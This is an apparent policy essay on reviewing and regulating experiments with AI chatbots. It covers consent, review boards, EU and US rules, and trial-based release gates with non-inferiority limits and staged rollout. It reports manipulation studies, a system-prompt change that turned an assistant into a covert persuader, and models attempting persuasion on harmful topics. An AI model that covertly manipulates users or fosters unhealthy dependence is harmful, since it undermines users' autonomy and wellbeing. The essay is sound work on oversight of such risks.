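Researchers have made a similar argument in medicine. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* describes a push to allow simple trials without ethical approval when they test changes to ordinary care that hospitals already make or would make anyway. It adds that randomisation alone may not turn an evaluation into research.

The argument is sound when both versions are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. It doesn't cover a company that makes its product worse for some people to see how they react, or researchers who have an AI pose as a trauma counsellor, as the Zurich team did on Reddit. The Facebook experiment is a harder case. The News Feed already filtered posts, because most users' friends wrote more than the users could read, and Facebook was free to change the filter. But users would probably have objected if Facebook had announced that it would hide up to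 90% of friends' positive posts from every user, so the experiment did not compare two acceptable policies.

Critics reply that tests by AI companies need review because they involve so many people, the conversations are intimate, and the company profits from the result.

A company's large number of users is a reason both to review its experiments and to run them. Suppose a new assistant personality seriously harms one user in 10,000. A university trial with 800 people would probably harm nobody. If a company with 500 million users tests the personality on 1% of them, it would harm about 500 people, which is a good reason for someone to review the plan first. But if the company releases it to everyone without a test, it would harm about 50,000.

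Large tests can also find harms too rare for any university trial to detect. If 10 in 10,000 people would have had a crisis anyway, the new personality raises the number to 11. With five million people in each group, that difference is about five standard errors from zero, so the company would almost certainly detect it if it recorded crises. Thumbs-up ratings don't record them.

Conversations with a chatbot can be intimate, which makes experiments on them less comparable to testing shades of blue. A person who confides in a chatbot every night may feel that a friend has changed, and has no way of knowing that the company changed it on purpose. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* considers the risk of most A/B tests minimal, but advises researchers who study sensitive subjects or manipulative techniques to use a website they control, where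 they can ask for consent or debrief people afterwards. An AI company controls its own product, so it could ask users for consent and debrief them.

The profit motive matters mainly because the company decides what to measure and may care more about subscriptions than wellbeing. McKee warns that commercial goals can conflict with researchers' duties to participants, and that participants have far less money and legal knowledge than the company. Some companies ask people to sign confidentiality agreements before trying a new model. Even if an agreement allows them to report harm, its legal language may frighten them into keeping quiet.

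A company should have to get a change reviewed if the change could plausibly affect people's emotions, relationships or political views, whether the company tests it on a few users or gives it to all of them. If only randomised tests needed review, companies would have a reason to stop randomising.

### What could fill the gap

In 2013 the law professor Ryan Calo proposed that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", small committees that would apply principles like those of the Belmont Report to research on customers. Such a board could act faster than a university ethics board and would understand the product.

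The board could not review every experiment. *The Upworthy Research Archive* contains 32,487 experiments by a single media company, and a full-time reviewer spending one hour on each would need about 16 years. Most product tests are harmless, so staff could sort them by asking whether the change could make people more attached to the chatbot, whether anyone at the company suspects that one version is worse, and whether minors will receive it. If the answer to any of these is yes, staff would send the test to the board. Because the company's own staff would answer the questions, the board should also check a random sample of the tests they let through.

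A company can abolish its own review board. In 2016 DeepMind created an independent panel to review its health business, after concerns about how a project with a London hospital trust had handled patients' data. The panel did not review experiments on users, but it was unusually open. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) named its eight members and published an annual report that covered the company's business model as well as its compliance with the law. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the health business would move to Google, and Research Professional News reported that this would end the panel.

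Companies could instead pay an outside board, as many drug companies do. Its members would not work for the company, but the board would still depend on fees from companies it reviews, and a company that disliked its decision could go to another board. A public register of applications and refusals would make this harder, because the second board would know what the first had decided. Maryland's rule on minutes would help for the same reason, though companies would probably try to have most of the text redacted as confidential.

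Publishing results would let outsiders judge the experiments afterwards. Upworthy's archive shows that a company's tests can become public without exposing its users, since the archive contains no information about individuals. Cornell's board decided that US research rules did not govern it, partly for that reason and partly because Upworthy had run the experiments alone, years earlier. But headline tests are not very embarrassing to a company, and if publication is voluntary, companies will tend to release the tests that make them look good. The reaction to the Facebook paper gives them another reason not to publish. Before each test that its board reviews, a company could register the test and the outcomes it will measure, and commit to publishing the results on a fixed date.

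Outside researchers could also take part in the tests. For example, a company could ask a random sample of people in an A/B test to answer a few questions about loneliness and dependence, and let a university team analyse the answers. People would agree to the survey, the university's review board would review the university's part of the study, and the team would have far more participants than it could afford to pay. The company would still choose which tests to open to researchers, so this would work better alongside a register than in place of one.

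The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires informed consent for some tests. Articles 60 and 61 allow companies to try certain high-risk AI systems on people in real-world conditions before putting them on the market, if a national authority approves the plan. Participants must be told the nature and aims of the test before they consent, and they can leave at any time and have their personal data deleted. A test can last up to six months, with a possible extension of six more.

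These rules would apply to a chatbot that a campaign built to influence how people vote, because the Act classes such systems as high-risk. Testing such a chatbot covertly would be difficult to do legally, since participants have to know the test's aims. But a companion or general assistant is not high-risk merely because people confide in it, and an A/B test on a product already on sale does not count as testing before release to the market. The Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but, as Akbulut and colleagues note, only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A slightly too flattering chatbot would probably fall below that threshold, and these articles would not require its maker to get consent from users, or approval from anyone else, before testing it on them.

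## Should a trial decide whether a persuasive or companion system is released?

A company could run all its experiments with consent and outside review, and then release the chatbot whatever the results. A rule called a *release gate* would change that by forbidding the company to release a system, or to release it widely, until it has produced specified evidence. For a persuasive chatbot or an AI companion, that evidence could come from a randomised trial.

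### Where trials count today

Google comes closest to having a release gate for persuasion. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google tests each new frontier model against a set of danger thresholds before its first release. A model reaches the manipulation threshold, which Google calls exploratory, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe harm on a large scale. Google fully reassesses later versions only if they have gained significant new abilities. It chooses how to run the tests, and one of its own governance bodies decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

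The tests of Gemini 3 Pro included a trial with 610 British participants, described in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Like DeepMind's larger manipulation trials, it compared information cards with a chatbot that could use manipulative tactics. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the cards on most measures, and Google found no significant difference between the two models. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below the threshold and acceptable to release.

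Google DeepMind (2026) calls its manipulation studies the foundation for how it tests its models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, more than to cyberattacks or weapons, and includes testing by outside groups. xAI has also begun to assess manipulation (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026). But Google's framework addresses severe, large-scale harm and has no threshold for a companion that leaves its users attached to it but no better off.

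The first version of OpenAI's equivalent framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger, and OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion after tests with people. The April 2025 version dropped the category and left persuasion to other policies, such as a ban on using OpenAI's models for political campaigning. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for new models. These tests score the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for example, includes mental health tests in which software plays the user. Such tests can show how a chatbot responds to someone in distress, but not whether real people come to depend on it. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but none for persuasion or emotional reliance.

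The law rarely requires a trial either.

| Rule | What it requires | Trial on people before release? |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device rules | Evidence that a chatbot sold as a treatment is safe and effective | Often, in practice |
| California's SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Disclosure, a suicide protocol, reminders for minors, annual reports | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | No unfair or deceptive practices, and answers to its inquiries | No |
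| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | An assessment of manipulation risk for the most capable models | Optional |

Even the US medical device rules don't always require a randomised trial, because a company can sometimes show instead that its product is equivalent to one already on the market. But a trial is hard to avoid for a new kind of psychological treatment. The FDA cleared Rejoyn, an app for depression, in 2024, after its makers had compared it with a sham app in a trial of 386 people. As of November 2025, the FDA had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI.

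The FDA mostly does not regulate low-risk products marketed only for general wellness, so a company can avoid the strictest rule by advertising its product as a friend rather than as therapy.

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to publish a protocol for conversations about suicide and to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. From July 2027 operators must also report each year how often they referred people to crisis services. An operator can comply without finding out whether its chatbot makes people lonelier. The FTC came closer to asking that question in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children before and after release. The FTC can punish a company for misleading or mistreating users,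 but it doesn't approve chatbots for release.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans harmful manipulation without requiring anyone to produce evidence first. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the Act and the code of practice both define such manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A developer can observe those outcomes before release only by testing the system on people, and an ethical test can't cause the significant harm that the law is concerned with. Akbulut's team therefore measured small, harmless changes in belief and behaviour instead.

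### The case for a gate

Proposals to test algorithms like drugs predate today's chatbots. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until their makers showed they were safe and effective. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in Wired in 2019 that AI systems with wide influence over people should go through staged trials, as drugs do.

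The obvious argument for requiring a trial is that it exposes far fewer people to possible harm than a release does. In the companionship trial by Kirk and colleagues, a friendlier personality caused an estimated one extra person in every 23 to come to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which amounts to about 35 people in the trial. If a company gave such a personality to ten million people and they responded the same way, about 435,000 more users would be affected, though the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 900,000.

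A company can limit the damage from a mistake in many products by withdrawing them, but withdrawing a companion can distress the people who have become attached to it, as Do and colleagues found. If a company finds out before release that a new personality creates attachment, it avoids having to choose later between leaving that personality in place and taking it away from the people it has affected most.

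The ratings that companies already collect also tend to favour friendly chatbots, whose appeal fades with use. Collecting more of these ratings would reduce random error but not this bias, so it would only make a developer more confident in the wrong answer.

In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the amount of manipulation in a model's replies didn't reliably predict its effect on people. They explain that if it predicted the effect closely, developers could measure the replies before release and wouldn't need participants, which would make testing much cheaper than a trial. Google's comparison of its own models had a similar result. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no detectable increase in its effect on people. Developers who relied on counting manipulative replies would have judged the newer model more dangerous, and might also approve a model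 that persuades people in ways nobody thought to count.

This last argument shows that trials provide information that other tests don't, but whether a company should have to wait for that information depends on how much a trial can reveal and what would be lost by waiting.

### What a trial would miss

Many people worry most about rare disasters, such as a suicide after months of conversation with a companion. Trials are bad at ruling these out. If a harm affects a proportion *p* of users, the chance that none of *n* participants suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is where the earlier limit for trials without a single case comes from. Statisticians call it the rule of three. For 2,000 participants it gives

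3 / 2,000 = 0.15%,

which would be 150,000 people among 100 million users. Only participants who received the suspect version count towards *n*. About 800 people had the friendlier chatbots in the companionship trial, so for a harm that none of them suffered the limit would be nearly 0.4%.

The same rule shows how many people a trial needs to find a rare harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one user in 10,000, a company would have to give the chatbot to about 30,000 people. One case would also prove very little, since people have crises whether or not they use a chatbot. Take the earlier example of a personality that raises the number of crises from 10 to 11 in every 10,000 people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group would need

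7.84 × (0.0010 + 0.0011) / 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million people,

where 7.84 is the square of the 2.80 standard errors used to size the earlier trials. No company could recruit that many paid volunteers. A gate could stop a chatbot that makes people noticeably lonelier on average, but it would let through one that drives a few users in every 100,000 to despair.

A trial is also slow compared with the pace of releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. If Google had begun a four-week trial of 3.6 Flash when its card came out, 3.7 Flash would have arrived before the trial ended. The basic income trial took longer. Velez and colleagues enrolled their first participants on 22 June 2026, finished the last survey on 1 October and dated their paper 25 November. All three Flash models came out between the first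 enrolment and the last survey.

The trials quick enough to decide a release are the least realistic. The single assigned conversation in the basic income trial had ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. A regulator that judged persuasive systems by survey experiments could therefore block products that would change very few minds in ordinary use. Quick trials of companions probably understate the effect instead, because people may talk to companions for hours a day rather than a few minutes.

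These two errors have different consequences. If a chatbot persuades few people who have to sit through its arguments, it will probably persuade even fewer who can ignore it, so a pass is fairly reassuring. It isn't conclusive, because people may trust a familiar assistant more than the one in the trial. A fail shows only that the chatbot could be persuasive if people had such conversations, so a regulator would also need to know how often they do. If a companion fails a trial in which people use it for only a few minutes a day, that is a serious warning, but a pass is little evidence of how it affects the heaviest users.

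Delaying a product that works also harms people, and opponents of gates usually stress this. If a million depressed people would have used a chatbot as good as Therabot, a three-month delay would leave them with worse symptoms during that time. In *Permissionless Innovation*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that companies should be free to try new technologies by default, unless someone makes a strong case that a particular one will do serious harm.

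Delaying a change of personality would harm users much less than delaying a more capable model. Judging by the companionship trial, a company that held back a friendlier version for three months would deprive its users of some enjoyment but no measurable benefit to their health. It could still release a more capable model in the meantime, instructed to keep the old one's manner. Thierer's argument is therefore strongest against a trial requirement that delays whole models, and weak against one that delays only the traits under suspicion.

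A rule that requires a trial before release can also be easy to avoid. Velez and colleagues turned an ordinary assistant into a covert persuader by adding instructions to its system prompt, without changing the model. A rule that applied only to new models would not cover this kind of change, or companies that build companions on someone else's model. To cover both, the rule would have to apply to changes in a product's behaviour, whatever their technical cause. It would still not affect propagandists who run open models on their own computers.

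### Testing a trait once

A company doesn't need a new trial for every model if it can measure how strongly each new model shows a trait that has already been tested. Kirk and colleagues measured friendliness by giving models the same 100 test prompts and having a language model score the replies from 1 to 10. The average score of released models rose by 0.95 points a year between 2023 and 2025.

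A computer can score 100 replies in a few minutes, so scoring fits even a three-week release cycle. A company would have to run a new trial only if a model scored above the level found acceptable in earlier trials, or if the company introduced an untested trait.

Attachment peaked with the moderately friendly chatbot, so a limit set at the friendliest version tested would still allow the one users became most attached to. The typical 2025 model was already more than halfway to that moderate level, so a limit below it could soon affect ordinary assistants as well as companions.

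The method also assumes that two models with the same score have the same effect. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, and a more capable model with the same score might produce more attachment because its jokes are better and it is better at telling lonely people what they want to hear. Researchers could check the assumption by repeating the trial every year or so on a current model. If models with a given score had begun to produce more attachment, the regulator would lower the limit.

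For manipulation, the link between score and effect is too weak for this approach, with one exception. If a model almost never tries to persuade people of something harmful, it hardly matters how persuasive it would be if it tried. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes a test of this willingness. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried to persuade in about a quarter of cases on plainly harmful topics. Among models released in the following six months, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on such topics, while Gemini got worse. A release rule could exempt models that reliably refuse from the trial and require one for models that comply. Few models would qualify for the exemption on ordinary political questions, which people have good reasons to ask a chatbot to argue about.

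### How much harm to allow

The simplest rule, releasing a system if its trial finds no significant harm, would reward companies for running small trials. If a new companion made users 0.2 SD lonelier than the old one did, a trial with 100 people in each group would still have about a 70% chance of finding no significant difference.

Drug regulators have a better method, the *non-inferiority trial*, for treatments that need only be about as good as existing ones. The researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment may be, and it passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. The burden of proof is then on the company, which has to show that the harm is small.

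Suppose a regulator allows a new companion system to worsen loneliness by at most 0.10 SD compared with a neutral chatbot. A company runs three trials, and each estimates a harm of 0.02 SD.

| People in each group | 95% interval for the harm (SD) | Significant harm? | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.26 to 0.30 | No | No |
| 800 | −0.08 to 0.12 | No | No |
| 3,000 | −0.03 to 0.07 | No | Yes |

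All three trials would pass a rule that required only "no significant harm". Under the non-inferiority rule, only the largest would pass, because only its interval excludes a harm of 0.10 SD or more. If the chatbot is in truth harmless, a trial needs about 15.7 / 0.10² = 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. Halving the limit to 0.05 SD would raise this to about 6,300. (Surveying people at the start as well would reduce these numbers, as it does in other trials.)

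By this standard, Google's finding that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak reassurance. Even if all 421 people in the study's chatbot group had used each model, the confidence interval would have extended about 0.14 SD either side of the estimate, too wide to meet a limit of 0.10 SD even if the two models had identical results. Google also reports that the effects did not come near its "alert threshold", which is closer to a preset limit. But the text of its report doesn't state the threshold's value, so outsiders can't judge how strict it was.

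The choice of outcome matters as much as the size of the trial. The friendlier chatbots in the companionship trial would have met a limit of 0.10 SD on emotional health. But if the regulator had also allowed at most 3 extra points of sadness when the week's conversations ended, they would have failed, since the estimate alone was twice that limit. Whether a friendly chatbot should be on the market would then depend on whether the regulator considers attachment a harm in itself or only a warning of harm to come, which more data wouldn't settle.

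A limit that sounds small can also allow substantial harm. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve and the loneliest 2.3% are in serious trouble, an average shift of 0.10 SD would put about 6,000 more people per million above that threshold. A regulator might accept that harm from a chatbot that also gives millions of people medical information, but not from one whose only benefit is entertainment.

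Small losses can also add up across versions. If each new version only has to be nearly as good as the last, five in a row could each lose 0.09 SD and still pass, leaving users 0.45 SD worse off. Comparing every version with one fixed reference, such as a neutral chatbot, would prevent this.

Another weakness of non-inferiority trials is that carelessness helps the company. If participants skip their conversations or secretly use another chatbot, the groups become more alike and the harm looks smaller. The regulator should require a minimum amount of use and fail any trial that falls short of it.

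### Releasing in stages

Companies already release some systems in stages. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a model that Google initially gave only to people who defend computer systems. This limits misuse, but it doesn't reliably show the model's effects, because the first users are unlike everyone else. If a company chose the first users of a new companion at random from everyone who had agreed to take part, each stage of the release would also be a trial.

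This answers the objection about rare harms if enough users agree to take part. Suppose 100 million do, and the new version again adds one crisis per 10,000 people. The company could divide the participants in either of two ways.

| | Get the new version | Keep the old version | Extra crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early release to a few | 2 million | 98 million | 200 |
| Release to most, hold a few back | 98 million | 2 million | 9,800 |

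Both arrangements measure the difference with about the same precision, because the smaller group determines most of the uncertainty. In each, the extra crises would put the groups more than four standard errors apart, so the company would almost certainly detect them. The second arrangement gets a good product to people sooner but does 49 times as much harm if the product is harmful. It suits a change that has already passed a smaller trial, or one there is little reason to suspect. The first arrangement suits a personality designed to make people feel close to it.

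The company could look for crises by counting conversations in which a user mentions suicide. But the new version could change how readily people confide such thoughts, so a rise in the count might reflect more openness rather than more distress. Surveys avoid that problem but reach fewer people. If 10,000 people in each group answered a survey, the company could reliably detect a difference in loneliness of about 0.04 standard deviations, provided that the new version didn't change who was willing to answer.

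Staged release fits best after an ordinary trial. A company might first test the new personality on a few thousand closely supervised volunteers, with a non-inferiority limit, and then release it to a random 2% of consenting users for three months. The trial would catch common harms before they reached many people, and the staged release could reveal rare ones. Only a system that exceeded the tested level of a trait would need both.

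Monitoring would continue after the full release. Google's framework allows it to revise its assessment of a model's risk after incidents. But a company that has given everyone the new version no longer has a comparison group. If reports of distress then double, it can't tell whether the chatbot is responsible or whether more people have learned how to report it. Keeping a small random group on the old version for a year would solve this, though old models cost money to run and the people in that group would miss any improvements. It is also useful to act on early signs. OpenAI noticed the problem with its GPT-4o update within two days and didn't need a year of data to reverse it.

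### Who should run the trial and set the limit

Google currently sets its own threshold for manipulation, designs the study, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model. Outside academics chair the committee that approved the ethics of the study, and independent testers put about 75,000 prompts to Gemini 3 Pro and found few openly harmful replies. But neither group could have stopped the release on the ground that the model was too persuasive.

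A company can also skip a step it has imposed on itself. Fortune (2025) reports that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a key safety report, which critics called a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The model was already in use when outsiders began asking for the safety evidence.

Competition weakens a voluntary gate in another way. Google's framework lets it consider what other companies have released when deciding whether a dangerous model's remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards, Google may reason that its own adds little risk. That is sensible for a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

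Companies should keep a role in the trials, because only they can assign their real users to versions at random, and they know the product best. But because a company profits when its product passes, it shouldn't choose the outcomes, the limit or the length of the trial. In drug regulation, the manufacturer pays for and runs the trials, while the regulator can comment on the plan beforehand and inspect the data afterwards. The same division would suit companion systems, with university teams analysing the results.

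Researchers can study traits, rather than products, without a company's cooperation. Kirk's team, several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran its trial on an open model. A public institute could keep running such trials, publish the level of each trait found acceptable, and score new models as they come out.

A public body that has to give its reasons should set the limit on harm, because setting it means deciding how much loneliness or attachment to accept in exchange for benefits that go partly to other people. Statisticians can calculate how many participants a limit of 0.05 SD would require, but they can't determine whether that is too much harm to accept. The body should hear from people who use companion systems, including those who say a chatbot keeps them going, and from families who believe one did harm.

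The regulator would also have to decide which users and how much use a pass covers. If a trial enrolled only adults who talked to the system for ten minutes a day, its result would not be evidence about a 14-year-old who talks to it for three hours. The regulator could limit the first release to adults and cap daily use until the company had tested the system on other groups. That would be easier to justify than a ban or a pass for everyone, but only if the company could reliably tell which users were adults.
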